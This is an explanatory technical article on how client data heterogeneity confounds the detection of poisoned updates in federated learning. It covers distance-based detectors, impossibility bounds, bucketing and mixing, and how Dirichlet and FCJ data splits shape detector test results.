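# Client heterogeneity as a confounder in detecting poisoned updates in federated learning

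## How a federated server looks for malicious clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each owner, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server combines the results into one global model and sends it out for another round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for phones, whose photos and typed messages could improve a model but are often too private or too bulky to copy into a data centre. Google later used it for its Gboard keyboard, and Apple for the voice classifier behind "Hey Siri".

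The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check a client's result against the examples that produced it. It can only compare the results with one another, or with its own reference, and treat the unusual ones as suspect. Honest clients also send unusual results, for example because they have a cheap camera or few photos.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device training, where the clients are phones or sensors, from cross-silo training, where they are organisations such as hospitals or banks. A cross-device system may have up to ten billion clients. It selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, of which 5% or more are expected to drop out, and most will probably never take part again. A cross-silo system has between two and about a hundred clients, and most join every round. So a server can build up a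 history of each hospital's behaviour, but usually not of each phone's.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues' algorithm, federated averaging, is the basis of most later systems. The server starts a round by sampling some of the available clients. Phones typically count as available only when they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends each selected client the current global model, Gₜ, a long list of numbers called parameters.

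Client k holds nₖ training examples. It splits them into batches of size B and goes through the whole set E times. For each batch b it nudges its working copy w of the model in the direction that reduces the error ℓ on that batch:

w ← w − η ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. When the client has finished, it has a local model Lₖ. Its update is the difference between that model and the global model it started from:

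Δₖ = Lₖ − Gₜ

The server then adds a weighted average of the updates to the global model, where n is the number of examples that the clients in the round hold between them:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

*Comparative assessment of federated and centralized machine learning* (2022) points out that an update is the sum of the client's batch gradients multiplied by −η, where η is the learning rate. The update therefore gives the direction and size of the change that the client's data made to the model. One of the digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters, so each client's update was a point in a space with that many dimensions. Detection usually means looking for points that lie in the wrong place.

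### Why honest updates differ

If training examples were assigned to clients at random, each client would hold a representative sample of the whole, and honest updates would differ only by chance. Such data is independent and identically distributed, or IID. Real clients hold non-IID data, since a phone contains what its owner photographs and types. McMahan and colleagues note that one client's error can therefore be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the error over all clients' data.

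Clients' data can differ in several ways. Under label skew, clients have different mixes of classes. For example, kangaroos are found in Australia and in zoos, and only one age group uses certain emoji. Under feature skew, the inputs look different, as when two people write the same word with a different slant and stroke width. Under quantity skew, some clients hold far more data than others. Avent and colleagues add cases where the same label covers different things, such as a parked car, which in winter is under snow only in some places, and cases where people would label the same thing differently. Real datasets probably mix all of these, but researchers mostly simulate label skew, often with a random split written Dir(α), in which a smaller α makes clients more uneven.

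Each kind of heterogeneity changes a client's update. A client with only one class of data pulls the model towards that class and away from the rest. The amount of data a client holds determines how many training steps it takes, which is E × nₖ / B for E passes over nₖ examples in batches of B. With three passes and batches of 64, a client with 640 examples takes 30 steps and one with 6,400 takes 300, so the second will usually end up further from the global model even if both hold the same kind of data.

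Hardware and networks also make clients differ, regardless of their data. Some phones have slow processors, little memory or a poor connection. A server may close the round before these stragglers report, or it may give every client a fixed time and accept however many steps each has completed, in which case slow phones send shorter updates. Systems that accept late results receive updates computed from an old global model, and the number of versions released in the meantime is the update's staleness. Because phones charge at night, the clients online at any moment come disproportionately from certain longitudes. Some differences come from faults, such as a bug that inverts pixels, a low-resolution camera, or a user who mislabels an example by tapping the wrong button. Avent and colleagues remark that noisy data and distorted updates amount to mild forms of poisoning, which is why they complicate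 detection.

### Poisoning and the case for a detector

An honest client follows the training procedure on its real data, while a malicious client sends an update meant to corrupt the global model, which is called poisoning. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers who can only tamper with a client's data from stronger ones who can change the update before the client sends it. Attackers also have different goals. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs, while a backdoor attack preserves accuracy but makes the model misbehave on inputs that contain a pattern the attacker chose. For instance, an attacker might add a small mark to pictures of green cars and label them "bird". The trained model would then classify green cars with the mark as birds but otherwise work normally.

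Plain averaging offers no protection against malicious clients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious participant can set any weighted average to any value. With eleven equally weighted clients, an attacker who knows the other ten updates and wants the average to equal U sends 11U minus the sum of those ten.

Some servers use robust aggregation, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of extreme ones, for example by taking a trimmed mean. Others use a detector, a rule that labels certain clients malicious and excludes their updates. Both approaches normally require the server to see individual updates. Most of these defences are therefore hard to run in privacy systems that use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates.

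### The three steps of a detector

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, took apart nine detectors for backdoor attacks and found the same three steps in each.

The server first chooses what to measure about each client. It can use the whole update or only the part for the network's last layer, where false labels have the strongest effect. Other detectors convert the update into frequency components, check whether it is consistent with the same client's previous update, or run the client's model on ordinary inputs and record the activity inside the network.

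The detector then compares updates to enlarge the differences between clients. Many detectors compute the distance or angle between every pair of updates. Some compare each client's update with that of the median client, which makes sense only if more than half of the clients are honest. Others compare it with an update the server trains on its own small, clean dataset. Detectors can also pool evidence from several rounds.

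Finally, the server applies a decision rule. It may drop a fixed number of the most suspicious clients, drop every client beyond a threshold, or run a clustering algorithm and keep the largest group. *GShield* (2025) groups updates by the angle between them and fits a normal distribution to the group presumed honest to set the threshold from the data.

These methods assume that honest updates cluster together and malicious ones lie far from them. Blanchard and colleagues make a strong version of this assumption, in which honest participants draw data independently from one common distribution, so that each honest vector is the true gradient plus random noise. Their guarantee also requires the noise to be small. With eleven participants, one of them malicious, the typical distance of an honest vector from the true gradient must be less than about a fifth of that gradient's length.

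Detectors usually assume that honest clients' updates cluster together and malicious ones fall outside the cluster. Ye and colleagues conclude that this holds only for IID data. A few detectors are based on the reverse assumption, that malicious clients under one controller send nearly identical updates while honest clients' updates vary. These detectors may wrongly flag honest clients that happen to have similar data.

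### A worked example

Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first improves the model on common classes, and raising the second improves it on one rare class. Eleven clients with equal amounts of data each send an update, which is a pair of numbers.

Nine honest clients hold an ordinary mix of classes. Their updates form a grid around (1.0, 0.0), with a first number of 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 and a second of −0.1, 0 or 0.1. A tenth client is honest but holds only the rare class, so its training pushes the model hard towards that class and away from the others, and it sends (−0.2, 1.6). The eleventh client is malicious. It trains mostly on ordinary data, adds a few relabelled pictures to plant a backdoor, and sends (1.3, −0.4).

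Krum, a distance rule from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each client by summing the squared distances between its update and the n − f − 2 nearest other updates, where n is the number of clients and f is the number of malicious clients the server prepares for. With n = 11 and f = 1, the sum covers the eight nearest updates.

| Client | Update | Distance from centre of cluster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
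| Nine ordinary honest clients | grid around (1.0, 0.0) | 0 to 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| Malicious client | (1.3, −0.4) | 0.50 | 1.96 |
| Honest client with the rare class | (−0.2, 1.6) | 2.00 | 31.54 |

Krum keeps the update with the lowest score. A detector built on the same score drops the update with the highest, which here belongs to the honest client with the rare class, so the malicious client stays in. The ten remaining updates average (1.03, −0.04), whereas the ten honest ones would have averaged (0.88, 0.16), so the global model takes a small step away from the rare class instead of towards it. No threshold drops the malicious client alone. A threshold between 1.96 and 31.54 drops only the rare-class client, and one between 0.30 and 1.96 drops both.

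A clumsier attacker who sent (−5, −5) would have had the highest score by far. But real attackers have good reason to keep their updates close to the cluster, which the client with the rare class has no reason to do. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) describe the same two errors in existing defences, which often flag honest outliers and let crafted updates pass when class mixes are uneven.

The assumption is also easy to break. The nine clustered updates lie a typical (root-mean-square) distance of 0.12 from their average, which has length 1.0, so they are well inside the one-fifth limit. Adding one honest client raises the typical distance to 0.61 and shortens the average to 0.89, which puts the updates well over the limit.

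### Error rates, and heterogeneity as a confounder

A detector's true positive rate is the share of malicious clients that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest clients that it flags. Ye and colleagues report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate. In the example, dropping one client gives a true positive rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 10%, since the rule misses the only attacker and flags one of the ten honest clients. Dropping two raises the true positive rate to 100% and leaves the false positive rate at 10%. Despite these good rates, half of the flagged clients are honest, and at the same two rates that share would grow if attackers were rarer.

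If a tenth ordinary client that sends (1.0, 0.0) replaces the rare-class client and the attacker stays, the attacker has the highest score, 1.87, and the rule correctly drops it. If instead an ordinary client replaces the attacker and the rare-class client stays, the rare-class client still scores 31.21 and the rule still drops it, even though no client is malicious.

Heterogeneity, meaning the ordinary differences between honest clients, is a confounder because it changes how anomalous a client looks, and an observer can mistake that change for the effect of poisoning. The malicious update was identical in the first two versions of the example, but the detector went from useless to perfect because the data on one honest client's phone was different. A researcher who ran only the version with ten ordinary clients would conclude that the detector recognised poisoning, when it had only measured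 distance.

Slow hardware can also make an honest client look malicious. If the server allows a fixed time for training, a slow phone sends a short update, and a rule based on update length will flag it whatever its data. The confounding is worse when the malicious clients in a test have different data or devices from the honest ones, because a detector can then score well by picking up that difference without responding to the attack.

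## Theory: when honest and malicious clients look the same

In the worked example, a distance rule dropped an honest client with rare data and kept the attacker. Theorists have proved that every rule has this problem, and that no server can guarantee a good model unless there is a limit on how much honest clients differ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) explains that a server should ignore a strange update from a malicious client but learn from one that reflects unusual data, and that it cannot tell which it has received.

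"Byzantine" clients may send anything, cooperate with one another and know what the honest clients send. The term also covers clients with software or hardware faults.

### Measuring how much honest clients differ

Most of the theory assumes that each client computes the gradient over all its data and sends it to the server. The update from one such step is the gradient multiplied by −η, where η is the learning rate, so results about gradients also apply to these updates.

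To describe heterogeneity, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use a condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. Let Fᵢ(w) be the error of model w on client i's data, and F(w) the average of these errors over the h honest clients. The condition holds if, for every model w,

(1/h) Σᵢ ‖∇Fᵢ(w) − ∇F(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇F(w)‖²

where the sum runs over the honest clients. The left side is the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. G (a number, unrelated to the global model Gₜ) measures the disagreement that remains at the best model, where the honest gradients cancel out but need not be zero. B measures how fast the disagreement can grow as the average gradient gets longer, which usually means further from the best model.

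The ten honest updates in the worked example had an average squared distance of 0.37 from their mean, and the mean had a squared length of 0.80. At that one model, the condition holds with G² = 0.37 and B = 0, with G = 0 and B² = 0.47, or with intermediate values of both. Separating G from B requires gradients at many models. The server cannot measure either number reliably, because the average covers only honest clients and the server does not know which clients are honest.

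Earlier theory used G alone, and Allouah and colleagues show why that fails with an example of two honest clients. Each client holds one data point and fits a one-parameter model w by least squares. Their gradients are w and 0. The average squared distance from the mean gradient is w²/4, which grows without limit as w grows, so no fixed G is large enough. The squared mean gradient is also w²/4, so the bound holds with equality when G = 0 and B = 1.

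### The two-scenario argument

The proof that no rule can always succeed relies on constructing two situations that look identical to the server.

Suppose there are 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and the model has one parameter w. The error on each client's data is half the squared distance between w and a best value, which is 1 for clients 1 to 20 and 0 for clients 21 to 100. In every round, the server therefore receives the gradient w − 1 from clients 1 to 20 and w from the rest.

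Suppose clients 1 to 80 are honest and clients 81 to 100 are malicious, but the malicious clients send exactly what an ordinary client would. Twenty of the honest clients have a best value of 1 and sixty have a best value of 0, so the model with the lowest average error across all 80 is w = 0.25.

Suppose instead that clients 1 to 20 are malicious and have invented data for which the best w is 1. The honest clients are then 21 to 100, and the model with the lowest average error on their data is w = 0.

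The server receives the same messages in both situations, so any rule produces the same model, no matter how long training runs. A rule that returns 0 is exactly right if clients 1 to 20 are malicious, but off by 0.25 if clients 81 to 100 are. Returning 0.125 gives the smallest worst-case error, because it is off by 0.125 in both situations.

A detector is in a worse position because it cannot choose a compromise between the two cases. If it flags clients 1 to 20 and they are malicious, it has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%. If clients 81 to 100 are the malicious ones, the same flags give a true positive rate of 0% and a false positive rate of 25%. In the second case, the malicious clients look entirely ordinary and do harm by giving common data extra weight. Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into an attack they call mimic, in which all malicious clients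 copy the updates of one honest client, so no filter can separate the copies from the original.

Allouah and colleagues' proof has the same structure but lets the clients' errors differ in curvature as well as in their best models. The first f clients have error (a/2)‖w − z‖², the last f have (a/2)‖w‖², and the n − 2f in the middle have ‖w‖²/(2K). The best model for the first f clients is z, a sets how steeply the error rises for the first and last f clients, and a larger K makes the middle clients' errors flatter. The server receives identical messages whether the first f or the last f clients are malicious. Allouah and colleagues then choose a, K and z to make the unavoidable error as large as possible while the honest clients still satisfy the (G,B) condition in both cases.

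*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a related construction in which two problems have different best models, but a valid robust aggregation rule returns the same result for both.

### The breakdown point and the error floor

Two limits follow from the proof. No algorithm can guarantee any bounded error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

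The right-hand side is the breakdown point. Below it, no algorithm can guarantee an excess error smaller than

(1/8μ) · f·G² / (n − (2 + B²)f)

Excess error is the gap between the model's error on honest clients' data and the lowest error possible, and μ is the minimum curvature of the honest clients' average error. More training rounds do not reduce this lower bound. The table gives the values for 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

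| B² | Breakdown point 1/(2 + B²) | Factor f/(n − (2 + B²)f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | No guarantee possible |

In the one-parameter example, the excess error of the compromise w = 0.125 exactly equals the floor. All clients have the same curvature, so B = 0 and μ = 1. When clients 1 to 80 are honest, G² is 0.1875, and the formula gives a floor of 0.0078. The excess error is ½ × 0.125², which is also 0.0078.

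A different arrangement shows why 20 attackers are too many at B² = 3. Suppose 60 of the 80 honest clients have gradients close to zero because their data barely affects the model. The other 20 honest clients pull the model towards some distant point z, and the 20 malicious clients pull it towards 0. The server cannot tell which of these two groups is honest, and since z can be arbitrarily far away, the error has no limit. This arrangement has B² = 3 because a quarter of the honest clients have some gradient g and the rest have almost none, so the average squared distance from their mean is about three times the squared mean.

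Karimireddy and colleagues had already proved an error floor proportional to (f/n)·G², but their breakdown point stayed at one half however much the clients' data differed. A breakdown point below one half helps explain why robust rules failed in Allouah and colleagues' experiments when each client had a single class of data and more than about a quarter of clients were malicious.

The floor is proportional to G², so it vanishes if G is zero. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is typical of very large models, which can fit every client's data. Each honest gradient is zero at such a model, so honest updates increasingly agree during training and attacks become easier to detect. Their guarantee still requires B² to stay below a limit that shrinks as the malicious share grows. G also cannot be zero where clients label the same input differently, since no model can fit both labels.

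### Bucketing and mixing

Theorists use a robustness coefficient κ to measure how close an aggregation rule can come to the floor. Suppose f of n clients are malicious. A rule has coefficient κ if, for every possible set of n − f honest clients, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the average squared distance of the honest updates from that average. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 for 20 malicious clients in 100.

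Allouah and colleagues prove that gradient descent with such a rule reduces the squared length of the honest average gradient to κG²/(1 − κB²) if κB² is below 1. With the smallest possible κ, this matches the lower bound up to a constant. Actual rules have larger coefficients. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) prove a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f) for a rule that limits the pull of distant updates. For 20 malicious clients in 100, the coefficient is 1, so the guarantee covers only B² below 1. The lower bound does not rule out a guarantee for B² between 1 and 3.

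The coefficient multiplies the differences between honest updates, so one remedy is to average updates together before applying a robust rule. Karimireddy and colleagues' method, bucketing, has three steps:

1. The server shuffles the n updates at random and divides them into buckets of s.
2. It averages the updates in each bucket.
3. It applies a robust rule, such as Krum or a median, to the bucket averages.

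Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which about half the clients send an update of +1 and the rest send −1. The true average is about 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, so a robust rule can estimate the average badly even with no attacker present. If the server first averages the updates in random pairs (buckets of two), about half the pair averages are 0, and their median is usually 0 too.

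Buckets of size s reduce the expected squared distance between honest buckets by a factor of s, but each malicious client can corrupt a whole bucket. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious, buckets of two leave up to 20 bad buckets out of 50, and buckets of three leave up to 20 out of 34, which is a majority. Krum with bucketing requires that less than a quarter of its inputs be malicious, so even buckets of two are too large when 20% of clients are malicious. Within these limits, bucketing followed by Krum or a geometric median has an expected squared error proportional to the malicious share times the honest variance, which is optimal up to a constant factor. This guarantee is an average over random shuffles, and the error can be much larger for an unlucky shuffle.

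*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) removes the randomness. Its method, nearest neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. If the rule alone has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) × (κ + 1). With one malicious client in 100, the multiplier 8f/(n − f) is about 0.08, a large improvement. With 20 in 100 it is 2, so the proven bound is worse with mixing than without it.

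The method did better in practice than this bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 17 clients, four of them malicious. Class proportions varied widely across clients, and the team recorded each defense's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Krum alone reached 10%, no better than guessing. Bucketing raised this to 36% and mixing to 70%, compared with 98% for plain averaging with no attacker.

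Neither method makes a detector more accurate. In the earlier worked example, mixing replaces each of the eleven updates with the average of the ten nearest to it, including itself. For each of the nine ordinary clients, those ten are the ordinary clients' updates and the attacker's, which average to (1.03, −0.04). The attacker's mixed update is the average of the same ten, so a detector can't distinguish it from those of the nine honest clients. The client with the rare class is averaged with the nine ordinary clients, which gives (0.88, 0.16). This reduces its distance from the rest from about 2 to 0.25, which protects the model from large errors, but it is still the outlier. With bucketing, a server that flags a suspicious bucket also flags the honest clients in it.

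### What the bounds leave out

The theorems bound the error of the final model, not the error rates of a detector, which can be high even when the model is accurate. If all honest clients held identical data, a rule could discard half of them and still train a perfect model, with a false positive rate of 50%. The two-scenario argument shows that a detector must fail in one of two constructed situations, but not how often real clients produce similar ones.

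The bounds also describe the worst case, in which the data are the least favourable that G and B allow and the attacker knows everything. They treat a faulty phone as Byzantine, so an honest client whose camera software inverts its pictures is classed with the attackers, though anyone interested in false positives would count it as honest. They also leave out slow phones and stale updates, since every honest client is assumed to compute its gradient on the current model and report on time.

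*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers malicious clients who can only mislabel their data and otherwise follow the procedure. Such a client's gradient is at most a distance A from the honest average, so f of them among n clients can shift a plain average by at most (f/n)·A. A robust rule, meanwhile, adds error by treating honest outliers as suspect. The paper proves that plain averaging has the better error bound when honest clients differ enough. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that one client can set an average to any value still holds, because it assumes that the client can send any message.

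Limiting attackers to false data does not by itself remove the floor, because the malicious clients in the two-scenario argument send only gradients that a client with invented data could produce. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) notes that guarantees for error on the training data are similar whether attackers can only poison data or can send anything, but it finds a gap in performance on new data. It measures how much changing one honest example can alter the trained model, since a model that depends heavily on single examples tends to do worse on new ones. Data poisoning adds an amount of order f/(n − f) to this sensitivity. When at least a third of clients are malicious, arbitrary messages can add a larger amount, √(f/(n − 2f)). The difference arises partly because an attacker who sends arbitrary messages can watch the training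 and change tactics, while a data poisoner has to choose its dataset beforehand.

*On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives G and B from a regression model in which each client has its own true parameters. In linear regression, G² reflects the distances between those parameters, plus sampling error. B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round, so with enough data the guarantee holds for any malicious share below one half. The error due to real differences between clients remains, however much data they collect. The analysis assumes that all honest clients' inputs have the same covariance. Allouah and colleagues' two-client example violates this assumption, since one client's input is 1 and the other's is 0, and clients with feature skew may violate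 it too.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) requires a limit on dissimilarity only at the starting model. Some finite limit always exists there, but a larger limit weakens the guarantee.

At the opposite extreme, where honest clients are almost indistinguishable from one another, a malicious client cannot deviate without standing out, as *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes. The paper also studies servers that must hide each client's entire contribution with random noise. This requirement creates an error floor proportional to G² even with no malicious clients, so heterogeneity increases the error from privacy protection as well as the error from malicious clients.

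### What extra information buys the server

The two-scenario argument depends on the server knowing only the clients' messages, but some detectors also give the server a small, clean dataset as a reference. In tests on six datasets, a server running the method from *FLTrust* (2020) trained models as good as those from plain averaging without an attack, even when a large fraction of clients were malicious. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) uses such a dataset to compute a reference direction for the updates. It suggests that the examples could come from data the server or its institution already holds, or from people who consent to share a few samples that staff then check by hand.

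With trusted data, the limit of one half no longer applies. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) prove that the model's excess error stays bounded even under strong attacks, as long as the server and at least one client are honest. The server does not have to know how many clients are malicious.

How much this helps an honest client with rare data depends on what the trusted set contains. In the 100-client example, genuine examples like those on clients 1 to 20 would let the server check that their updates fit real data, but examples that all resembled the majority's would give it no new evidence in those clients' favor. Covering every rare kind of client would require knowing what data those clients hold.

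Gaucher and colleagues let the server take better steps between rounds by using a rough substitute for the clients' average error, computed from a small trusted dataset or supplied by one trusted client. This reduces the number of rounds, but the final error is still of order f/(n − 2f) · G²/μ.

Another approach is to reduce G itself. *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) has clients weight their training errors by class so that their differing class mixes no longer pull the model in different directions. As clients gather more data, the gradient differences caused by label skew disappear. Reweighting does not remove feature skew, because it does not make one client's pictures look like another's. Malicious clients can also distort the weights, and do the most damage by putting all their weight on the class that honest clients weight least.

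A server can also keep records of past rounds. If clients compute gradients on small random batches, honest gradients contain noise in which an attacker can hide. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce this noise by having each client send a running average of its gradients. According to Gaucher and colleagues, the server needs to track individual clients over time to reach the best possible error when gradients are noisy, but not when they are exact. Averaging over time doesn't remove the differences between clients, because an honest client with rare data deviates in the same direction every round, as a patient attacker does.

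Messages from earlier rounds matter more when only some clients take part in each round. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) notes that a round may then contain a malicious majority even if most clients overall are honest, and that no rule using only that round's messages can reliably tell the two groups apart. If a fifth of a very large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round, the chance of a malicious majority is about 0.6% in any one round and 47% in at least one of 100 rounds. This result does not apply to a server that also uses messages from earlier rounds, but such a server needs clients that return, and few do in cross-device training.

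## How simulations produce uneven clients, and what published tests used

The theorems describe heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B, but experimenters cannot set these directly. They usually simulate clients by dividing a public dataset among them. How they divide the data determines which honest clients look unusual, and so affects how often a detector flags them.

Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, explain why researchers prefer dividing an ordinary dataset among simulated clients to using real federated data. Privacy rules make real federated datasets hard to obtain, each one has a fixed set of clients, and it is difficult to tell how uneven those clients are. Dividing an ordinary dataset lets researchers choose the number of clients and the degree of skew, although Li and colleagues concede that the result may not capture real distributions.

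Most of these tests use the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs, 50,000 of them for training, in ten classes.

### Sharing out each class with Dir(α)

The Dirichlet distribution produces random sets of shares that add up to one. *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling* (2023) gives the usual procedure for a Dir(α) split among N clients:

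1. Draw N shares at random from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α.
2. Give each client its share of the examples in one class.
3. Draw new shares for the next class, and continue until no class is left.

A large α gives clients nearly equal shares of each class, while a small α gives most of a class to one or two clients. The table shows typical outcomes for a small and a large α with five clients and three classes, A, B and C, of 1,000 examples each.

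| Client | α = 0.1: A / B / C | Total | α = 10: A / B / C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 380 / 20 | 400 | 170 / 220 / 210 | 600 |
| 2 | 930 / 0 / 850 | 1,780 | 240 / 180 / 150 | 570 |
| 3 | 0 / 10 / 0 | 10 | 200 / 270 / 180 | 650 |
| 4 | 70 / 0 / 130 | 200 | 140 / 190 / 280 | 610 |
| 5 | 0 / 610 / 0 | 610 | 250 / 140 / 180 | 570 |

With α = 10, every client has all three classes and about 600 examples. With α = 0.1, two clients have only class B, and client 2 has 178 times as much data as client 3. Client 2 therefore takes 84 training steps in three passes with batches of 64, while client 3 takes three. At α = 10, every client takes between 27 and 33 steps. Client 2 also gets 59% of the weight if the server weights updates by number of examples.

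Lowering α changes the label mix and the quantity of data together. If a detector flags more honest clients at α = 0.1 than at α = 10, the cause could be their unusual classes, the length of their updates, or both, and a sweep over α cannot separate these causes.

The link between α and client size has a simple formula. With N clients and C classes of equal size, the standard deviation of client size, as a fraction of the average size, is

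√( (N − 1) / (C(Nα + 1)) )

When CIFAR-10 is split among 100 clients, each client has 500 images on average, with a standard deviation of about 470 at α = 0.1, 220 at α = 0.5 and 50 at α = 10.

### A second algorithm with the same name

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, used the Dirichlet distribution to draw a class mix for each client instead of a set of client shares for each class. They then gave every client exactly 500 CIFAR-10 images according to its mix. This varies the label mix without varying the quantity of data, so it avoids the problem above.

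This procedure draws clients' data from a finite dataset. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) notes that once earlier clients have used up a class, fewer classes remain to draw from. The last clients created therefore get class mixes that depend partly on what is left.

The two algorithms also use α differently. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall class proportions, so with ten equal classes each class gets a parameter of α/10. The per-class algorithm uses α itself as the parameter. This changes the probability that two random examples from the same client belong to the same class. With ten equal classes, that probability is 10% for IID data. With α = 0.5, it is about 25% under the per-class algorithm but 70% under Hsu and colleagues' version. If a paper reports only "Dirichlet with α = 0.5", readers can't tell which version it used.

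Measuring the finished split avoids this ambiguity. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions p and q:

H = √( ½ Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)² )

The sum runs over the classes. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The paper applies it to labels, quantity and feature values.

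Skewed data also makes training harder when no client is malicious. In Hsu and colleagues' most skewed settings, federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 86.0% for a model trained on all the data in one place. Changing the server's update rule raised federated averaging's accuracy to 76.9%. Low accuracy in a test with attackers therefore does not by itself show that the attackers caused it.

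### Fixed classes and group bias

An older way to make clients uneven is to give each a fixed number of classes. McMahan and colleagues sorted the 60,000 MNIST training images by digit, cut them into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two shards. Every client had the same amount of data, but most had only two digits. *FedNoisy* (2023), a benchmark for learning from mislabelled data, includes a version in which the researcher sets the number of classes per client. Hsu and colleagues consider the sorted splits somewhat unrealistic because real class mixes are more complicated.

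Fang, Cao and colleagues introduced another split in 2020 as part of their work on poisoning attacks, and many security papers have copied it. Khan and colleagues call it FCJ. It has one setting, the bias b:

1. Divide the clients into C groups, one for each of the C classes.
2. Send a fraction b of the examples of each class to the group with the same number.
3. Divide the rest of that class equally among the other groups, so that each gets (1 − b)/(C − 1).
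4. Within each group, hand out the examples to clients at random.

(Khan and colleagues print the fraction in step 3 as b/(C − 1), but the shares of a class add up to one only with 1 − b on top.)

With CIFAR-10, 100 clients and b = 0.5, each group of ten clients receives 2,500 images of its own class and about 278 of each other class, so each client has about 250 images of its main class and 28 of each other class. With b = 0.1, every group gets a tenth of every class, which is an IID split.

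### How Dir(α) and FCJ differ

Khan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 100 clients using both Dir(α), with α at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and FCJ, with b at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Under Dir(α), some clients had many times more data than others, and the number of classes per client varied widely. Under FCJ, nearly every client had about 500 images, and every client had all ten classes except at b = 0.9.

They then counted each client's pictures in each of the ten classes and plotted the clients so that those with similar counts lay close together. With b above 0.2, the FCJ clients formed tight clusters, because step 4 makes all clients in a group nearly identical. The Dir(α) clients did not form such clusters. Khan and colleagues conclude that FCJ is uneven overall but IID locally, and that Dir(α) is closer to real federated datasets, in which clients also differ greatly in size and often lack some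 classes.

The table compares the splits by two calculated measures, for CIFAR-10 and 100 clients. The Dir(α) rows refer to the per-class algorithm.

| Split | Chance that two examples on one client share a class | Standard deviation of client size (average 500) |
|---|---|---|
| IID | 10% | 0 |
| Dir(0.9) | about 19% | about 165 |
| Dir(0.5) | about 25% | about 220 |
| Dir(0.2) | about 40% | about 340 |
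| Dir(0.1) | just over 50% | about 470 |
| FCJ, b = 0.5 | 28% | close to 0 |
| FCJ, b = 0.9 | 81% | close to 0 |
| Two classes per client | 50% | 0 |

FCJ with b = 0.5 and Dir(0.5) concentrate the average client's classes about equally, but Dir(0.5) also varies client size, while FCJ puts clients in groups. At the most uneven settings, FCJ concentrates each client's classes more than Dir(α) does, yet Khan and colleagues found that a trimmed mean withstood attacks better under FCJ. Client size or grouping is probably part of the reason for this difference.

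The groups also affect detectors that cluster updates. With ten groups of ten near-identical honest clients, a detector that keeps only the largest cluster might discard most of the honest clients. A detector that looks for suspiciously similar clients might flag whole groups. Either error would be weak evidence of how the detector performs on real clients, because the groups come from the way the researcher divided the data.

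### Noise, quantity and natural splits

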